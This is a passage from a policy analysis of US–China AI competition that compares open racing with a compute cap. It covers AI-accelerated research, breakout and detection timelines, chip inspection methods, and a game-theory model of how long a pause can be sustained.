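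Even a strong correlation wouldn't show that arms races cause war. States arm when they expect a fight, so an arms race can result from the same quarrel that later leads to war. These studies also look at states building up known kinds of weapons, while a race to invent something new could shift power suddenly. A model by Bas and Coe is closer to the AI case. In it, a strong state watches a weaker one develop a new weapon, and the strong state's estimate of how soon the weapon will be ready predicts preventive war better than the existence of the program does. By that logic, a race could stay peaceful for years and become dangerous near the end.

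### The case that racing is tolerably stable

The main reason for optimism about open racing is that leads in AI have been short. Even Scher and colleagues, who want a halt, estimated that the nearest Chinese company would need only about six months to catch up if the United States paused. A government that expects to catch up in six months has little reason to start a war, and one with such a small lead can hardly dictate terms to a nuclear power.

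Techniques also spread between countries. Katzke and Futerman concede in a footnote that if progress is gradual, its benefits will probably cross borders and no country will pull far enough ahead to dominate. They add that rivals would see a country slowly gaining a lead and have time to spy on it or intervene. The second point makes gradual progress seem less safe than the first does, but gradual progress would at least give governments time to think.

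Open racing has no agreed limit to violate. A government that sees its rival finish a very large training run may be alarmed, but the rival has broken no promise, and nobody at home can demand that the government punish a violation. Under a cap, the same training run could breach a treaty and start a crisis. This advantage disappears if governments adopt MAIM, since they would then be using threats to set limits for each other.

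Sarah Kreps goes further in her chapter of the Kreps collection, arguing that a faster race could be safer. She thinks the most dangerous period is the one before human-level general AI arrives, when nobody knows what rivals can do or intend to do. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union stumbled through crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She argues that moving quickly would shorten that period, and that the finished AI might help governments predict how others would react in a crisis.

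Her argument depends on rivals being able to follow each other's progress through published tests, the size of training runs and similar signs. She admits that a state that is open about its work could lose out to a secretive one. She also put human-level general AI 15 to 30 years away, so the race she considered fast was still fairly slow. A fast, secret race would shorten the dangerous period but make it harder for anyone to know what was happening.

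### AI research is speeding up

Short leads are reassuring only if they stay short. They might grow if AI greatly speeds up AI research, because a company slightly ahead could use its better models to extend its lead.

The best evidence on this is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over eleven weeks, METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data on model performance, training compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff would not have been surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 or 3 times. METR's main measurement, based on an index that combines benchmark scores,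 gave a speedup of 1.9 times, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the number ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR suggested that this last figure is lower either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which makes its recent progress look faster than it was, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. But much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which research often lacks.

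By contrast, Google DeepMind reported in October that it had seen no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). About 88 percent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. At the end of November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, The News International reported. The two companies may have been progressing at different speeds in October, or they may measure progress differently. Either way, the evidence for a doubling comes from one American company.

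Stability depends on whether rivals speed up together. Suppose one developer is six months ahead and doubles its pace while the other continues as before. A year later, it is eighteen months ahead at the slower developer's pace. With METR's lower speedup figure of 1.3, the lead would be about ten months, and with the higher figure of 3, it would be two and a half years. If both developers double their pace, the technical gap stays the same, but the one behind can cover it in three months instead of six.

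Some companies are now trying harder to keep their methods from spreading. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers. The redactions may slow its competitors, but they also leave foreign governments guessing how large the lead is, the kind of uncertainty Kreps considers most dangerous. Theft could narrow the lead again, as it did in many of the games.

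The acceleration also gives governments a reason to expect the race to end sooner. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at AI doubling the pace of progress, and Cotra thought in early November that the company had already crossed it. Days later, Anthropic said in a public, amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models. If Bas and Coe are right that the expected finishing date matters most, such announcements could make a preventive attack more likely even while the actual lead is still short.

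## How much warning a cap gives and what states can do with it

In an open race, a government has to guess when its rival will finish. A cap should make the guess easier, because a state that wants to break out must first collect chips and then run them for weeks, months or years while inspectors look for them. The other side benefits only if it notices the breakout soon enough and acts fast enough.

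### The parts of the delay

A secret breakout starts with covert preparation. The violator diverts chips, installs them somewhere and finds the electricity to run them. Then it trains until it reaches the capability that the cap exists to prevent. Before that happens, its rival has to detect that something is wrong, attribute the activity to someone and confirm that it breaks the agreement, reach a political decision, and carry out a response. The warning is useful if

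$$P + D + A + C + R < P + T$$

The breakout time is the preparation time, P, plus the training time, T. D is the time from the start of training to detection, and A, C and R are the times needed for attribution, the political choice and the response. P appears on both sides, so a long preparation does not help a government that fails to detect it. If spies notice chips going missing before training starts, D is negative and the government gains that extra time.

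Breakout time ends when the violator gains the dangerous capability, which may be long after it crosses the legal limit. This is one reason to set the limit low. A hidden cluster of 100,000 chips could pass the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in MIRI's draft within hours, too fast for anyone to react. But if a dangerous system takes 10²⁷ FLOP, the violator would by then have done only a thousandth of the computation needed.

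### What is left after the delays

Suppose the danger begins at 10²⁷ FLOP and each chip delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. (This is lower than the 10¹⁵ given earlier for an H100 at low precision because it assumes training at higher precision on chips that are often idle waiting for data.) To reach that total, 16,000 chips take about five years, 100,000 take about 290 days, and a million take about 29 days. The table subtracts three sets of delays, in days. These delays are illustrative, since no government has had to respond to an AI breakout.

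| | Quick | Middling | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 7 | 60 | 180 |
| Attribution | 7 | 30 | 60 |
| Political decision | 3 | 30 | 90 |
| Response | 1 | 30 | 60 |
| **Total delay** | **18** | **150** | **390** |
| Days left, 16,000 chips | 1,790 | 1,658 | 1,418 |
| Days left, 100,000 chips | 271 | 139 | −101 |
| Days left, 1,000,000 chips | 11 | −121 | −361 |

By the same arithmetic, the largest number of chips that can safely stay hidden is about 1.6 million with short delays, 190,000 with medium delays and 74,000 with long delays. A government that is slow to decide therefore needs much more thorough inspections than one that has settled its response in advance.

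These numbers could be too low, because a violator would also need time for experiments before the main run and for further training after it. They could also be too high. If each chip performed 10¹⁵ operations a second, 100,000 chips would finish the main run in 116 days, and even the mid-range delays would be too long.

The delay in reaching a political decision may be the hardest to shorten. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A, one reader imagines an Indian company that publishes a vague paper on a technique that makes its model smarter. Academics email the American regulator, which has 200 employees and many other complaints to handle. By the time its talks with the Indian regulator make progress, European and American companies have probably copied the technique. Worrying test results appear a month later, and the news takes another month to reach a president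 busy with a war. A secret cluster of 100,000 chips would surely get attention faster, but a state could also break out through a series of such ambiguous steps.

### How inspectors would notice

A state can break out of a cap using chips it has declared or chips it has hidden. Declared data centers hold far more chips, so a forbidden run there would be fast, but inspectors would already be on site, and expelling them would raise the alarm on the first day. A hidden cluster would probably be smaller and slower, but inspectors might never find it.

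*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips from the factory onward rather than relying on finding secret data centers. Secret data centers may be hard to detect, and new methods increasingly allow training to be split across many sites, so a violator might not need a large one. Chips pass through a narrow supply chain that governments can watch. Inspectors could begin at once by counting the chips in each declared data center and installing cameras to make sure none leave.

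Later, chips could report their own location. A chip would answer messages from servers around the world, and the time each answer took would show roughly where the chip was. This works only if nobody can extract the chip's cryptographic key, because anyone who had the key could fake the location.

Inspectors also have to find out what the declared chips are doing. Scher and Thiergart describe several ways:

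- In compute accounting, the operator keeps a register of every job. Inspectors re-run a sample of the jobs in a data center that both sides trust, and the operator shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run.
- Bandwidth limits would let, say, 128 chips exchange data quickly with each other but only slowly with the outside. The slow link can carry text to customers but not the much larger flow of data needed to train one model across many such groups.
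- Secure processors attached to the chips could compare what is in a chip's memory with the job that the operator declared.
- Interviews and whistleblower programs can reveal almost any kind of violation, and need no new technology.

Inspectors cannot judge each site separately, because unexplained computing can be combined across sites. If the operator of a site with 100,000 chips can account for 95 percent of its chip-hours, the rest is equivalent to 5,000 chips, which would need almost 16 years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP. The unexplained chips at twenty such sites, working together, would need 290 days.

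Most of this equipment is not ready. Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that the vast majority of the methods needed years of research, although physical access could often substitute for them. Engineers have since started building some of it. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the firm's own pilot system, which re-runs jobs on a single rack of Nvidia chips. It also describes a testbed at the startup Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team tries to defeat verification devices and publishes the failures too. The hardware would be cheap by industry standards. Kokotajlo estimates, according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary, that it would cost less than $10 billion initially and perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent of the cost of each new data center.

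A cap adopted this winter would therefore depend mostly on people. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors who work alongside employees and can question them would make it extremely difficult to hide an unapproved training run. That seems plausible for declared sites, but inspectors cannot question the staff of a site they don't know about.

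### How much a state could hide

The best-known estimate comes from Plan A. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the plan's authors think that the two governments could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips. Most sit in data centers too large to conceal, and sales records from Nvidia, TSMC and others would lead to the rest. The authors calculate that a covert project on the missing 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. (Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, also wrote some of Plan A.)

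A small percentage can still be a lot of chips. Plan A's scenario has the equivalent of about 200 million H100s in the world at the start of 2029. Of those, 1.5 percent would be 3 million, enough to finish the example run in ten days. The scenario's branch about a Chinese covert project assumes a smaller diversion of about 500,000, which could finish the same run in 58 days.

Plan A's estimate of a decade is so much longer because it covers the time a covert project would take to match top human experts and then start improving itself, which Plan A expects to take far more compute than one run of 10²⁷ FLOP. In the scenario, open racing would have reached superintelligence about a year after the pause began. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement could not see why a covert project would need more than ten years for the same work, especially when everyone else has to publish their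 research.

The authors replied that about half of the 200 million chips would have gone to AI research, which is 200 times what the covert project has. If progress were proportional to chips, the project would need two centuries. So the estimate assumes either that hidden researchers gain a lot from progress elsewhere or that the extra chips in an open race bring sharply diminishing returns. A modest change in either assumption could change the estimate by years.

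Several commenters doubt that compute will remain such a bottleneck. They expect researchers to discover a much more efficient way for machines to learn, and under Plan A's publication rules a covert project would hear of it when everyone else did. The AI Futures Project takes this possibility seriously. It writes that an AI that keeps learning on the job, which some companies in its scenario think they are close to building, would be "a huge gift" to any covert project. It wants most progress to come from added compute, because ideas can leak to a covert project in a way that chips cannot.

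Another commenter thinks covert projects would be less likely to succeed than Plan A estimates. The commenter would prefer to dismantle the chip supply chain altogether, and puts the chance that espionage would then expose a covert project above 70 percent. The commenter also believes that most chips fail after about five years of use. If so, a project lasting more than a decade would have to replace its entire stock, probably twice, from factories that inspectors were watching. Plan A puts the chance of a covert project reaching top-expert level undetected before 2040 at about 10 percent.

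Many people have smuggled chips past American export controls, though nobody has tried to hide them from a treaty. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. The median would be roughly a third of all the compute in China. Indictments and press investigations alone account for nearly 300,000.

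These figures do not refute Plan A, since 660,000 chips would be only a third of one percent of the stock in its scenario. The smugglers' customers had no need to hide from Beijing, which could count their chips if it wanted the deal to work. But if Beijing wanted to cheat, it would start with a large supply of chips that American records do not place in China. In the example, 660,000 chips finish the run in 44 days, which would leave time to spare only under the quick set of delays.

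### What a government can do with the time

A government that has confirmed a breakout can choose among several responses. The times below are rough judgments.

| Response | Time to take effect | Effect on the crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Demand talks or an inspection | Days to weeks | Calming, unless the violator is playing for time |
| Harden defenses | Weeks for software, years for much else | Mostly calming |
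| Impose sanctions | Months to years | Raises tension slowly and leaves room for a settlement |
| Restart one's own program | Weeks to years | Reduces the fear of losing, but probably ends the cap |
| Sabotage or bomb the project | Hours or days if prepared, otherwise months | Most likely to escalate |

Talks are the easiest response to a suspected violation, and the channel for AI incidents that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September would be an obvious place to start. But a violator's chips keep running while the talks go on. Setting a deadline helps, as does requiring the suspected state to switch off the disputed site until inspectors have seen it.

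States could harden their defenses by fixing software before a more capable AI can attack it, or by stockpiling medical supplies. Hardening threatens nobody directly, although a rival might see some measures, such as dispersing missiles, as preparation for war. It would do little against a superintelligence that could find weaknesses its targets had never thought of.

Sanctions are too slow to stop a run that will finish in two months on chips the violator already owns. They are better suited to the decade-long project that Plan A describes, which would need replacement parts that sanctions could cut off.

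Being able to restart training can give a government the confidence to wait. Suppose a rival is training on 100,000 hidden chips, and inspectors find out on day 60. A government with a million chips of its own can do the same run in 29 days, so it can spend about 200 days on talks and inspections and still finish at the same time as the rival. If both sides have the same number of chips, the one that starts later finishes later. The calculation also holds only if the government has kept its researchers together and can switch its chips to training at once. A rival that sees the restart may also decide that the cap is over.

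Sabotage could work quickly. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes research finding that relatively cheap attacks could disable the top AI data centers for months. A successful attack would extend the breakout time, leaving more time for sanctions, or for talks if the victim is still willing. But the attacker has to know where the chips are, and a government that plans to rely on sabotage has to prepare its access in peacetime. If discovered, those preparations would look like a plan for a first strike.

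Plan A would arrange in advance for each side to be able to destroy the other's data centers. American data centers would be in Mongolia, within China's reach, and their chips would stop working unless China kept sending an encrypted message to continue. Chinese data centers would be in Canada under the same terms. If one side detected a violation by the other, it would stop sending the messages to the other's data centers and destroy them.

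Stopping the messages is quick and, unlike bombing a building, can be reversed if the government finds it has made a mistake. Strikes in Mongolia might also be less likely to start a war than strikes on Chinese or American soil. But neither measure reaches a hidden cluster, whose owner would have made sure that its chips didn't need the messages. Threatening these measures can deter a covert project by putting the owner's legal data centers at risk, but carrying them out can't stop a project that goes ahead anyway.

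Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* also warns that if detection takes several days, the intelligence explosion might be over by then, or the violator might copy out its models and methods just before losing the data centers. Even the 18 days in the table's quick column would then be too long. Only an automatic cutoff would be fast enough, and it would leave no time to check whether the alarm was real.

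### Setting the cap by breakout time

Under a proposal written shortly before the September 2026 summit between Trump and Xi, governments would set the permitted level of AI so that a skilled, well-funded team would need at least two to three years to get from there to a dangerous level. The author defines dangerous AI as AI that can improve itself without human help or that can enable biological attacks on people. The idea of basing a limit on warning time is borrowed from the Iran nuclear deal, which aimed to keep Iran at least a year from a bomb.

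The proposal measures the safety margin in time because AI helps to build its successors, so going from 80 to 100 percent of the way to a dangerous system takes less time than going from 60 to 80 percent. A model that is safe in itself can therefore still be too advanced to permit, because a violator who started from it would reach a dangerous system too soon. The proposed margin is two to three years, in the hope that the true margin will be at least one year, which should be enough for slow institutions to react.

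Regulators could lengthen the breakout time by permitting only weaker models or by allowing each company fewer chips. The author guesses that a pause permitting OpenAI's GPT-6 with a given number of chips might have about the same breakout time as one permitting Anthropic's older Fable 5.0 with twice as many. If someone leaked a more efficient training method, regulators would lower one of these limits.

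The author thinks self-improving AI is only one to two years away at the current pace, and so leans toward destroying the weights, or trained settings, of GPT-6 and of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1. But this would set AI back only as far as the best models anyone can already download, which the author estimates are six to eight months behind the leaders. Self-improving AI would then be 18 to 32 months away. Deleting models would therefore reach the target only if the slower estimate is right. Otherwise, governments would also have to cut the number of chips. Inspectors would also have trouble confirming that nobody had kept a copy of the weights.

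Even so, two to three years would change the choice of responses. All three sets of delays in the table would fit within that time, and governments could try talks and sanctions before anyone had to consider sabotage. But nobody knows how to measure the breakout time of an AI project. Physicists can calculate how long a given number of centrifuges would take to enrich uranium for a bomb, whereas an estimate for AI depends on research that nobody has done yet. Each government would also have an interest in the answer.

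### Warning in an open race

Governments get some warning even without a cap. Companies release models and announce data centers, satellites can photograph construction, and spies and departing employees supply more information. States can also improve their monitoring on their own. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that US intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI compute that do not depend on another country's cooperation.

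Open racing lacks a baseline. When every company is building the largest cluster it can afford, one more large cluster is little evidence of whether a rival is close to a decisive lead. A government can watch its rival's progress every month and never reach a point where it clearly has to act. Under a cap, an undeclared cluster of 100,000 chips is a violation whatever its purpose, so D and A can both be much shorter. The political decision may also take less time if the parties have already agreed on what follows a violation.

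A racing government also needs less warning, because its researchers and chips are already at work and it can respond to a rival's advance by continuing. A government that has honored a strict cap for five years may have to rebuild its teams before it can restart, so the same 290 days are less useful to it.

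## Why response time shrinks while a cap holds

Governments that accept a cap may stop training stronger models while factories keep making chips. Data centers install the new chips to serve customers, but most of those chips could also train a forbidden model. A breakout that would take a year when the cap begins might therefore take half as long two years later, even if nobody has cheated.

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) calculates how much time would be lost this way. Gan models a pause between a leading country and a follower about six months behind, beginning when the leader's AI can automate software engineering.

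### How long a paused leader stays ahead

Suppose the leader stops and the follower doesn't. The follower advances through its own research, at speed a, and through diffusion, meaning whatever it learns, copies or steals from the leader. Diffusion closes a fixed share δ of the capability gap G each month, so it slows down as the gap narrows and less remains to copy. The gap changes at the rate

$$\frac{dG}{dt} = -(a + \delta G)$$

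If the gap is G₀ when the leader stops, then t months later it is

$$G(t) = \left(G_0 + \frac{a}{\delta}\right)e^{-\delta t} - \frac{a}{\delta}$$

The follower catches up when this reaches zero. Solving for that moment gives the catch-up time:

$$T^* = \frac{\ln(1+u)}{\delta}, \quad \text{where } u = \frac{\delta G_0}{a}$$

u is the ratio of the follower's progress from diffusion to its progress from its own research at the moment the leader stops. If u is 4, the follower gets four units of progress from diffusion for each unit of its own. Once the gap has halved, diffusion supplies only two units, so the follower's total speed has dropped from five to three. A leader that stops will therefore stay ahead for longer than the size of its lead suggests. A follower that was six months behind and keeping pace would catch up in six months if all its progress came from its own research, but would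 need about twelve if diffusion had supplied 80 percent of it.

The six- and twelve-month figures come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which puts the American lead at four to eight months and gives about a year as a guess for how long China would need to catch up if the United States halted. The implied share of the follower's progress that comes from diffusion is sensitive to these guesses. If catching up takes a year, the share is 94 percent with a four-month lead and 58 percent with an eight-month lead.

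Gan's full version adds acceleration in the follower's own research. Compute doubles every six months, so it quadruples each year, which only doubles the pace of that research. More capable models speed it up further. Gan fits this version so that the catch-up time still starts at 12 months, with diffusion supplying 81 percent of the follower's initial progress.

Suppose both countries pause. Neither trains a better model, so the gap between them stays the same. But a follower that starts cheating later has more compute to cheat with. If it starts on the first day, it catches up in 12 months. If it starts after a year, it needs 8.61 months, and after two years only 5.74. The mid-range delays used earlier add up to 150 days, so after two years they would leave the leader less than four weeks before the follower catches up.

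A fixed deadline for inspectors would soon be out of date. A rule that they must detect any breakout within a year would be just adequate at the start. A year later, the follower could already be ahead by the time inspectors detected its breakout, even if they took only ten months.

### What it costs to deter a breakout

Having time to respond doesn't settle whether either government will comply, so Gan adds a game in which each chooses to pause or to advance in secret. The payoffs, with the leader's first, are:

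| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| Leader advances | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

To get these numbers, Gan values survival at 1 and strategic control at 4. The two countries split control equally unless one breaks out and the other fails to respond. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. Mutual restraint is worth 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5 to each country, and a race is worth 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0. A successful breakout is worth 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2 to the violator and leaves its rival with 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6.

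Without monitoring this is a prisoner's dilemma, and both countries race. Monitoring makes cheating riskier. If one country cheats, inspectors find out at an average rate of m times per month. When they do so within the response window, w, the other country restarts its own program and both end up in the race. The chance that they miss the breakout until it is too late is $e^{-mw}$. Cheating doesn't pay as long as

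$$3.2\,e^{-mw} + 1.0\,(1 - e^{-mw}) \le 2.5$$

which simplifies to

$$m \ge \frac{\xi}{w}, \quad \xi = \ln\frac{3.2 - 1.0}{2.5 - 1.0} \approx 0.383$$

The quantity ξ measures how tempting a breakout is compared with cooperation. Because the response window w is in the denominator, halving it doubles the monitoring needed.

Monitoring costs each country 27m, and neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating instead of racing, so m can be at most 1.5/27, or about 0.0556. This maximum equals the minimum m needed to deter cheating when the window is 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window. If the window is shorter, inspections good enough to deter cheating cost each country more than it gains from the deal.

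Assuming that the leader can restart the moment it hears of a breakout, the response window equals the catch-up time:

| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Monitoring needed (findings per month) | Payoff after paying for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.638 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.491 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.299 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.044 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.699 |

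The payoff from racing is 1.0, so both governments still slightly prefer the agreement at month 18 but would rather race by month 24. The window passes its critical value at month 18.9. Inspectors could still deter a breakout after that, but in this example neither government would fund them well enough to do it.

### What moves the date

Gan varies several of the inputs:

| Change | Last month at which cooperation is possible |
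|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never possible |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Both sides do equal, verified safety research | 25.5 |

Doubling the cost of monitoring raises the critical window to 13.79 months, longer than the 12 months available on the first day. Halving it keeps cooperation possible until month 31.8 of a 36-month pause. By then, catching up would take a violator as long as the rest of the pause, so the leader's scheduled restart would come first.

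Each month the leader needs to restart shortens the agreement by about four months. A government that dismisses its researchers during a pause therefore makes the pause harder to sustain, apart from what it would lose if the pause ended.

Safety research helps because it makes cooperation more valuable without making cheating more attractive. In the baseline, the follower learns about safety half as fast as the leader. In Gan's simulations of a three-year pause, the risk of catastrophe falls by about a third if the agreement requires both to do the same amount of safety research and inspectors can verify it. Applying that cut to the game lowers the risk under cooperation from 10 to 6.8 percent and the critical window to 5.44 months, without changing how fast the follower catches up.

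A leader can also lengthen the window by guarding its secrets. Halving the rate of diffusion increases the initial catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months, while halving the growth of the follower's research capacity increases it only to 13.3. Plan A's policy of publishing research shortens the window.

### Rivals that are nearly equal

A lead gives the leader time to respond because the follower has to close the gap first. The follower closes the last part of the gap most slowly, since it has little left to copy and has to rely on its own research. In Gan's baseline, that research is equivalent to only what 1.7 percent of the leader's compute would produce.

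If the follower has as much compute as the leader, it can close a six-month gap in 4.4 months without any diffusion. Deterring the follower then takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the baseline, which is more than either country would pay for, so the agreement cannot start. Halving the cost of monitoring would make the agreement possible again, because the critical window would fall to 3.45 months.

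If the two countries are also equal in capability, any secret progress puts the violator ahead. Gan then has to assume how big a lead would be decisive. If a decisive lead equals the progress a developer makes in the first 12 months at full speed, cooperation is possible until month 12.4. If six months' worth is enough, cooperation is never possible.

The United States and China are far from equal in compute. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. But an agreement could bring the two countries closer. Forethought points out that under Plan A, China's compute would rise from a tenth of the United States' to more than half in 2040, and China would also catch up on algorithms because everyone would have to publish them. In Gan's model, a follower with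 half the leader's compute and no diffusion closes a six-month gap in 6.0 months, which is already too fast at the baseline cost of monitoring.

Shorter response times complicate the case for keeping rivals level. A state that is close behind may worry less about a rival's open advance, since it can soon match it. But when rivals are this close, each side has less time to notice a secret advance.

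### How far to trust the result

The direction of the result is much more reliable than the date. The response window shrinks in every variant Gan tries, except the one where it is zero from the start. Doubling the time that full-speed AI development would take moves the date only from month 18.9 to 19.1. The date depends far more on the values in the game, which Gan chose for illustration. No evidence shows how much a government values control compared with survival. If the leader would get 55 percent of the control in a race instead of half, the follower gains less from cooperating, and the date moves to month 10.8.

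The risks in the game are also milder than those in Gan's own simulations, where a race at full speed ends in catastrophe 80 percent of the time and a three-year mutual pause reduces this to 2.3 percent. If the game used the simulations' risks, a leader that caught its rival cheating would rather keep waiting than join the race. Its threat to restart would therefore not be credible, and no amount of monitoring would deter the follower. After 6.1 months, safety research would have made a race survivable enough for the threat to be credible, but cooperation would then be possible only until month 10.4.

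Gan also tries a much less dangerous scenario, where a race carries a 28 percent risk. The threat to restart now works from the beginning, but governments gain so little from pausing that the agreement lasts about three days. So an agreement can be shorter if governments fear AI either more or less than Gan's baseline assumes, and they may not agree on how much fear is warranted.

Deterrence in this game also provides only weak safety. At the start, the required monitoring would take 31 months on average to find a breakout and has only a 32 percent chance of finding one in time, so a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. Reducing that to 10 percent would require a detection rate of about 0.19 per month and cost each country 5.2, over three times what cooperation is worth to it. Even if both countries paid the most they were willing to, a breakout on the first day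 would succeed 51 percent of the time. The governments in Gan's model accept this risk because they care only about average payoffs. A real government that thought its survival was at stake might well refuse.

Even adequate monitoring does not guarantee cooperation. If one country expects the other to cheat, its best choice is still to race. Monitoring in effect turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, in which mutual restraint and mutual racing are both self-sustaining. A cap could therefore fail in its first month if the two governments stopped trusting each other, even with plenty of response time left by Gan's account.

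The response time also depends on what counts as losing. Gan assumes that a breakout succeeds as soon as the follower passes the frozen leader. But after passing it, the follower has nobody to copy from and slows down. In the simulation, a leader that ignores the breakout for the full 36 months is still the first to build AI that surpasses top human experts in every field, at month 39.6. If losing means only failing to reach that point first, this breakout fails, and the leader has much longer to respond. The baseline fits a world where even a temporary lead can do serious harm, for example through cyberattacks.

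The model's most important limitation for crisis stability is that the victim can only restart or keep waiting. No government can impose sanctions, sabotage a data center or bomb one. A government that sees its response window closing therefore cannot attack while it still has time, although this may be one of the most likely ways for a cap to end in war. As a result, the model addresses when governments would stop cooperating but not whether they would do so peacefully. It also leaves out false alarms, and its inspections cost money but reveal no secrets that a rival could exploit.

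Harsher responses could keep cooperation possible for longer, but only if the threat is believable. Suppose that a violator caught in time ended up with 0 instead of 1.0, because its rival destroyed its data centers. By Gan's formula, the critical window would fall to about 4.4 months, and cooperation would be possible until about month 30. Forethought doubts that the threat would be believable under Plan A, because if it were carried out, both countries would probably lose their data centers, chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of their economies.

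### Capping chip production as well as use

The response window shrinks because compute grows. If the parties also froze the stock of chips, a breakout in the third year would be no faster than one in the first. Gan's equations would then give a constant catch-up time of about 15 months, longer than 12 because compute would no longer grow during the breakout either. If chips wore out and nobody replaced them, the window would slowly lengthen.

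A cap on production can help without stopping growth completely. Gan assumes that compute quadruples every year. OpenAI's did, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), but the world's total stock only tripled in 2025. More recent figures suggest a further slowdown. In October, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated that the computing power of newly sold chips doubles every nine months.

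Plan A would itself slow the growth of compute after 2033. Forethought cites the plan's figures, in which compute grows about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033 and then 26 to 100 percent a year until 2040. The five-year pause falls in the slower period. If compute grew 100 percent a year and Gan's other numbers stayed the same, cooperation would be possible until about month 42. If it grew about 60 percent a year, near the middle of the range, cooperation could last the full five years. But these calculations assume a follower as weak as Gan's, and Plan A would have made China much stronger than that by 2035.

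Where the new chips go also matters. Gan's violator secretly runs its normal research program with compute that grows along with the country's total, which describes a government that misuses its declared data centers without the inspectors noticing. A hidden cluster of 100,000 chips does not get faster when the country installs a million more at inspected sites. If inspectors can follow every new chip from the factory to a monitored site, growth mainly increases what a violator could do with declared chips.

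Algorithms could still improve if the number of chips were frozen, so Scher and colleagues would restrict research as well. A better training method would shorten a breakout, just as more chips would. Plan A would ban the use of any published algorithm that seems too dangerous, but a violator could adopt all the banned ones at once.

Forethought nevertheless leans toward halting the construction of chips and chip factories, at least at first, and letting AI improve slowly through software. To keep covert projects from benefiting from the software improvements, it suggests improving security and designing algorithms that work well only on very large clusters or on approved projects' specialized hardware. If those measures worked, a violator with a stolen algorithm would still need many chips to benefit from it.

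## What inspection reveals and what it exposes

The shorter the response time, the more closely each government has to inspect the other. Supporters of caps count this inspection as a benefit in itself. A government that cannot see what its rival is doing tends to prepare for the worst, so facts both sides can check should make each less afraid.

American officials made this argument to the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on their July 1962 meeting, the US ambassador, Llewellyn Thompson, told the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev that people naturally fear the unknown and that Soviet secrecy led the American military to prepare for threats that might not exist. In *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, President Kennedy (1963) likewise blamed ignorance and misunderstanding for the recurring waves of fear between the two countries.

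Inspectors who find that a huge new AI data center only serves customers can remove it from the worst-case estimate. But inspections can also cause alarm by showing that the rival is closer than anyone thought. In the racing models described earlier, rivals who can see that they are nearly level may cut corners on safety. The reassurance also ends when the inspections do, as the United States found when its inspections in Russia under the New START nuclear treaty stopped.

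Some governments have more to lose than others when inspection reveals the facts. After meeting Khrushchev, Thompson reported that the Soviet leader was obsessed with the idea that the Americans wanted to locate his missiles. Thompson thought Khrushchev probably cared even more about hiding how weak he was.

### Three inspections or seven

At the time, the two countries were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments could detect an underground explosion from far away but could not always tell it from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to send inspectors to the sites of suspicious tremors. TIME's *World Test Ban Chronology* records that in August 1960 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year, against the 20 the United States wanted. In November 1961 it withdrew the offer, saying that the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies".

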